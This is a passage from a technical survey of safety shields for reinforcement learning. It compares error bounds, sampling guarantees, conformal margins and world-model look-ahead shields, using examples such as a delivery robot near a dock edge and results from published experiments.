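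The union bound again adds little. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends an error bound from a finite set of points to a whole region by adding the logarithm of the number of points to the confidence term. For 10ᵈ points in d dimensions, this adds about 2.3d, or about 14 in six dimensions.

Data from one point in a cell can't be used to infer anything about the rest of the cell unless the system is smooth. With the smoothness limit L from before, the model's error changes by at most 2L per unit of distance. In a cell of width 0.1, every coordinate is within 0.05 of the center, so the error anywhere in the cell exceeds the error at the center by at most 0.1L, or 0.2 when L = 2. Reducing this to 0.01 requires cells of width 0.005, which means 64 trillion cells in six dimensions.

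*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a bound for the entire state space that depends on such a Lipschitz constant. The bound limits the error in the average next state, but that error can be small even if the model has the wrong probability of a rare fall. The constant is also often unknown. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) estimates it from sampled trajectories, but if none of them crosses the dock edge, the estimate leaves out the place where the robot's behavior changes most abruptly.

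Better-shaped cells can't remove the exponential growth, even if the abstraction only needs to be accurate on average. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, treat an abstraction as a lossy compression of a system's trajectories. For deterministic systems without control inputs, they derive a lower bound on the average deviation between real and abstract trajectories. In the theorem they build on, the average squared deviation with N code words in m dimensions is at least a constant times N^(−2/m). Halving the typical deviation therefore multiplies the minimum number of code words implied by the bound by 2ᵐ, or 64 in six dimensions.

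### The largest error in a random sample

A guarantee that covers all but a small share of the states is much easier to obtain. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) draw N independent pairs of a state and a control input from a fixed distribution. For each pair, they measure the gap between the real system's next state and the model's prediction, and they keep the largest gap. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the gap for a new pair from the same distribution exceeds this maximum with probability at most ε.

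The proof starts with any threshold that the gap exceeds with probability greater than ε. The largest of N sampled gaps stays below that threshold only if all N do, which happens with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.01 and N = 299, this bound is 4.95%, so 299 samples give 95% confidence. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states or dimensions, and the proof doesn't assume smoothness.

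But the remaining 1% can contain errors of any size. If the samples come from the delivery robot's own runs, all 299 miss the dock edge with probability 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%. The largest sampled error is then zero, which leads to the true statement that the model is exact on at least 99% of the steps. This still allows an average of one completely wrong prediction per 100-step episode. Limiting that average to 0.05 requires ε = 0.0005 and therefore 5,990 samples.

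The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples. If a shield makes the robot visit some states up to 50 times as often, as it did at the dock edge, the uncovered 1% of steps can become 50%. An engineer who can place the robot anywhere could sample all states uniformly instead, but an uncovered 1% of the volume can still be a wide region. In six dimensions, a cube that spans 46% of every coordinate's range takes up only 1% of the space.

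The method also needs an error that can be measured at each sampled state. Akella and colleagues compare one observed outcome with one prediction, which works if the system is nearly deterministic. In a random environment, a single fall to which the model assigned a low probability could make the largest gap useless as a bound. Using the total variation distance (TV) instead requires many repetitions from the same state. In the previous section's example with five possible next states, measuring 299 random state-action pairs to within 0.01, with 90% confidence overall, takes about 18 million samples, compared with 294 million for all 4,000 pairs. The same 18 million would be enough for a model with a million states if each action still had five possible outcomes.

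Akella and colleagues used the largest gap as the size of a random disturbance in simulation, and tested controllers against it before running them on hardware. They did this for small wheeled robots and for a four-legged robot, whose low-level controller runs 100 times for each step of the simple model. The controllers reached their goals in varied tests without further tuning. But passing the simulation doesn't prove that a controller is safe on the hardware. The simulated disturbance changes direction at random, while a real modeling error might push the robot the same way at every step.

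*Symbolic Abstractions From Data* (2021) applies a related idea within each cell. For each cell and action, the method records which cells the sampled transitions lead to. It then guarantees that at most a share μ of new samples from that cell lead anywhere else. The list of next cells could be any subset of all N cells, so the number of samples the standard bound requires per cell and action grows in proportion to N. With 1,000 cells, four actions, μ = 0.01 and 95% confidence overall, the total is about 282 million samples, almost as many as for the uniform bound. A narrow strip along the dock edge could still fall in the 1% of its cell that the guarantee doesn't cover. Such omissions can matter for control. In a power-system test in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, a PAC-learned abstraction classified some states as controllable that a calculation from the known model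 did not.

### States that some policy can reach

A shield can make the robot's own data unrepresentative by changing which states are common. One can avoid this problem by asking how often any policy could reach a state, instead of how often the current one does. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) call a state δ-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. The dock edge is δ-significant even if the current policy never goes there, because another policy could go there in every episode.

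Their agent explores without a reward function and must afterwards be able to plan for any reward it receives. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each state and step, invent a reward that the agent earns only by being in that state at that step, and train policies to collect it.
2. Change those policies so that they choose a random action on arrival, which provides data on every action there.
3. Collect episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the whole set.
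4. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts.

In a model with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, no policy then takes an action in a significant state more than 2SAH times as often as that state and action occur together in the data. This limit holds for all policies before the engineer computes any shield, unlike the ratio in Ross and Bagnell's bound.

With enough data, the learned model predicts the expected return from the start of an episode to within ε, for every policy and every reward function at once. If the reward is 1 for the first fall and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the failure rate, so the model also predicts the failure rate to within ε. This holds for the agent with any shield that the model can represent. The guarantee requires on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and terms that matter less for small ε. Jin and colleagues also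 prove that any method with this guarantee needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. Planning for a single known reward takes fewer episodes by a factor of S.

For 1,000 states, four actions, 100 steps and ε = 0.05, the first formula gives about 10¹⁹ episodes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists later improvements, including one by Ménard and colleagues that needs on the order of SAH(S + log(1/p))/ε² episodes, where p is the allowed error probability. That formula applies when the total reward per episode is at most 1, as it is for a first fall, and gives about 160 billion episodes. Both figures are worst-case orders of magnitude, and a particular environment may need far fewer episodes. Both exceed the 118 billion single samples that a uniform bound required for the same precision with a simulator. But the agent doesn't need a simulator that can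 start in any state, and the guarantee doesn't depend on states the agent can't reach.

A larger δ may save data, but many rare states together can matter. Jin and colleagues set δ = ε/(2SH²), so that all insignificant states together change the expected return by at most ε/2. In the example, this means covering states that occur only once in 400 million episodes, even under the policy most likely to reach them.

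The guarantee concerns predictions from the start of an episode, but a shield compares risks in the robot's current state. Jin and colleagues point out that the TV between real and estimated transitions can't be small everywhere, because of the insignificant states, which no policy reaches often. If the robot does end up in one, the risks computed there may be completely wrong. This kind of exploration also deliberately sends the agent to the dock edge and makes it try every action there, so the method is better suited to a simulator than to a real warehouse.

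### Sampling dangerous states on purpose

If the engineer suspects which states are dangerous, she can sample them more often and then correct for the oversampling. Importance sampling makes this correction by multiplying each observation by its ordinary probability divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose the robot meets a hazard in one episode out of 10,000 and falls in half of those encounters, so the hazard causes 0.00005 falls per episode. Estimating this rate with a typical error of 10% takes about two million ordinary episodes. If the engineer instead sends the robot to the hazard in half of all test episodes and counts each fall there as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a fall, about 300 episodes give the same precision. The same weights can turn targeted measurements of the model's error into an estimate of L_P.

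The calculation requires the hazard's frequency in ordinary operation, and it covers only hazards that the test includes. If the engineer concentrates on the ramp and never tests the dock edge, no weight can make up for the missing observations, and the estimated failure rate will be too low. Tests therefore usually mix ordinary and targeted episodes.

A program can also search for hazards that nobody suspects. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor of failures on data from earlier versions of an agent, which failed more often. They used it to choose difficult starting conditions and reweighted the results. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this method found failures and estimated failure rates orders of magnitude faster than ordinary testing, in minutes to hours instead of days. The gain depends on the final agent failing in situations similar to those in which the earlier versions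 failed.

Such a counterexample search can prove that a shield or model is wrong, but an unsuccessful search proves little about the states it didn't test. A search for states where the robot's model predicts danger would test the ramp and skip the dock edge. Finding the error requires searching for real falls or for disagreements between the model and the real environment.

### Conformal margins

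A shield can add a safety margin based on recent or held-out errors instead of bounding the model's error in advance. Conformal prediction is a simple way to choose the margin. It sorts N errors from data not used in training, from smallest to largest, and uses the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. The next error exceeds this margin with probability at most α if the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

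For α = 0.05, conformal prediction needs only 19 calibration errors, and the margin is then the largest of them. A quantile bound would need 59 samples for 5%, compared with the 299 it needed for 1%, because it holds with 95% confidence for the particular sample drawn. The conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration samples as well as new states. With 1,000 calibration errors, this difference is small, since the true coverage would typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of 95%.

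In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) use this method to park simulated vehicles from camera images. Their world model, a neural network, predicts how a compressed version of the scene will change, and a second network converts those predictions into positions and angles. From each of 1,000 held-out runs, they take the largest scaled error over all coordinates and prediction steps, so the resulting margins cover a whole predicted path at once, up to 6.4 seconds ahead for the car. The shield accepts a plan only if the vehicle would stay safe anywhere within the margins and could then brake to a stop.

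The 95% guarantee applies to one plan carried out without replanning, and only at the end of each 0.2-second block of actions. It covers errors in the predicted motion but not errors in recognizing obstacles. Kim and colleagues state that it doesn't hold for all the candidate plans at once. The planner examines 1,344 candidates per cycle for the car, so even if 95% of them stayed within their margins, about 67 would not. If the planner tends to choose plans whose errors look favorable, the selected plan is no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. Those runs also followed recorded actions of experts and other controllers, so the theorem has to assume that the plan the shield selects is exchangeable with them.

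In November 2026, Kim and colleagues reported no violations in 288 trials, 96 in each of three settings.

| Setting | Success with full shield | Success without conformal margins | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 84.4% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| Tractor with trailer | 82.3% | 72.9% | 60.4% |
| Car in a photorealistic scene | 99.0% | 97.9% | 84.4% |

In the tractor-trailer runs, 34.4% were unsafe without the shield. Without the margins, some unsafe runs remained in the first two settings. The extra caution made the vehicles more successful, unlike in the tasks where worst-case shields reduced reward. There were no violations in 288 trials, but the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is still about 1% for scenarios like those in the test.

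*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the margin while the agent runs. The simulated robots face friction, mass and other properties that change between episodes. The program infers these properties from recent transitions, predicts the next state for several actions the policy proposes, and subtracts a margin from the predicted distance to danger. It chooses among the actions that still look safest, or takes the one with the best score if none passes.

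The theorem assumes that the prediction error at each step stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − δ. An unsafe step can then occur only if the error exceeds the margin or no safe action is available. If b is the probability that no safe action is available, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most δ + b(1 − δ). The experiments set δ to 2%, so the bound permits 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 even if a safe action always exists. All 20 could occur close to obstacles, because the bound, like L_P, is an average over time.

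Kwon and colleagues trained each method three times and also tested it with physical properties outside the training range. Combining a shield with safety-oriented training generally led to fewer violations than the baselines, with competitive returns. The shield skips its check when the robot is far from danger, so it checked actions in 7% to 29% of steps. They learned the model used for the margins from a separate dataset of 1,000 episodes and ran all tests in simulation.

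### Shields that look ahead in a learned world model

Several shields drop the small abstraction with its table of risks and simulate possible futures in a world model. They can therefore work with images and continuous spaces, where computing an exact risk for every state is out of the question. Their guarantees, where they have any, assume more about the model's error than the preceding methods measure:

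| Shield | Assumption about the model's error | States covered by the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Latent shielding, 2021 | None, and no guarantee | None |
| First Atari version, 2023 | The transition probabilities are exact | All |
| Approximate model-based shielding, 2023 | TV at most ε/n for a look-ahead of n steps | All |
| Version for continuous spaces, 2024 | Kullback–Leibler divergence at most ε²/(2n²) | All |

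*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding. The agent learns a world model together with a network that labels simulated states as safe or unsafe. Before each action, the shield simulates several futures under the current policy, and if too many are unsafe, it tries other actions. If it finds no safe action, it acts at random. He and colleagues say that safety in the real environment isn't guaranteed and depends on how accurately the model captures that environment.

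They tested the shield on a grid with forbidden cells and on a car that has to stop near a cliff, with five trained agents per setting:

| Environment | Test violations per episode, without → with shield | Training violations, without → with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2.25 → 0.30 | 2,306 → 1,262 |
| New grid layouts | 33.7 → 4.5 | 15,309 → 14,018 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 → 0 | 90 → 58 |
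| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 → 0.18 | 158 → 92 |

The shield helped less during training than afterwards, because the model first has to learn to recognize danger. An untrained model might label every state unsafe and prevent the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. He and colleagues therefore switched the shield on gradually, and these agents earned more reward early in training than agents shielded from the start. They also compared their agent with one whose shield had access to the simulator. That agent never entered a forbidden cell on the grid, and its world model predicted the grid less accurately. They suggest that the model had trouble representing states it had never seen.

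In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) added a backup policy trained to avoid violations, and networks that estimate the danger beyond the end of each simulated future. They calculated how many futures the shield must simulate to estimate risk accurately, assuming the simulation uses the true transition probabilities. They left the error of the learned model to future work.

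Their next paper, on approximate model-based shielding, supplied the missing theorem, which makes an assumption about every state. The assumption uses a distance that compares next states under the current policy, averaged over that policy's actions. Further training changes the policy, so it can break the assumption even if the model stays the same. When the check fails, safety depends on the backup policy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

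Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is convenient for continuous distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half this divergence, so their assumption limits TV to ε/(2n). Over n steps, the model's error adds up to at most ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for the randomness of the simulated futures. The ε/n in the earlier theorem leaves the same ε/2 only if it bounds the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the TV.

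The Atari experiments used ε = 0.09 and a look-ahead of 30 steps, so the TV would have to be at most 0.0015 at every state. Each check used 512 simulated futures, which under the theorem gives a confidence of only about 75%, compared with 99.95% for an exact model. For environments with finitely many states, Goodall and Belardinelli also calculate how often the agent must have tried each action its policy uses. In a grid with four actions and four possible next cells, the formula gives about 11.5 million tries per action in each state for 95% confidence at that state.

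Nobody measured whether the Atari models met the assumption. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a small divergence between the model's internal states implies a small divergence between the real states, if the internal state keeps all relevant information from the past. Training reduces the divergence between internal states, but only on average over a replay buffer, so the dilution argument applies too.

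In 2023, they counted violations over 10 million training steps in five Atari games, with one run per game. The comparison agent used the same world model without a shield.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
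| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

The best scores were about the same or higher with the shield. In Enduro, a racing game, two agents without a world model crashed less than the shielded agent. The shield was supposed to keep the probability of a violation within 30 steps below 10%, but the shielded agent averaged about 0.4 violations per 30 steps. That average includes early training, when the model was still poor, and violations may come in clusters, so the average doesn't show how often the trained shield missed its target.

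The 2024 experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the quickest route often passes through hazards. At first, the agent kept steering toward the hazard while the shield braked. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also penalized the agent for predicted violations. The table compares the shielded agent trained with the simplest penalty to an unshielded agent that uses the same type of world model and an adaptive penalty. Results are averaged over five runs.

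| Task | Violations, unshielded | Violations, shielded | Return, unshielded | Return, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 24,996 | 9,354 | 19.15 | 17.32 |
| PointGoal2 | 52,157 | 29,720 | 15.78 | 10.64 |
| CarGoal1 | 28,639 | 11,423 | 11.23 | 8.87 |

The shield cut violations by 43% to 63%, but the agents learned more slowly. In a run of PointGoal1 ten times as long, the version with the simple penalty became unstable, while the two versions with more elaborate penalties remained stable. One of these penalties searches for simulated futures that break the safety rule and reduces their influence on the policy. These counterexamples come from the learned model, so they can't reveal a hazard that the model doesn't contain.
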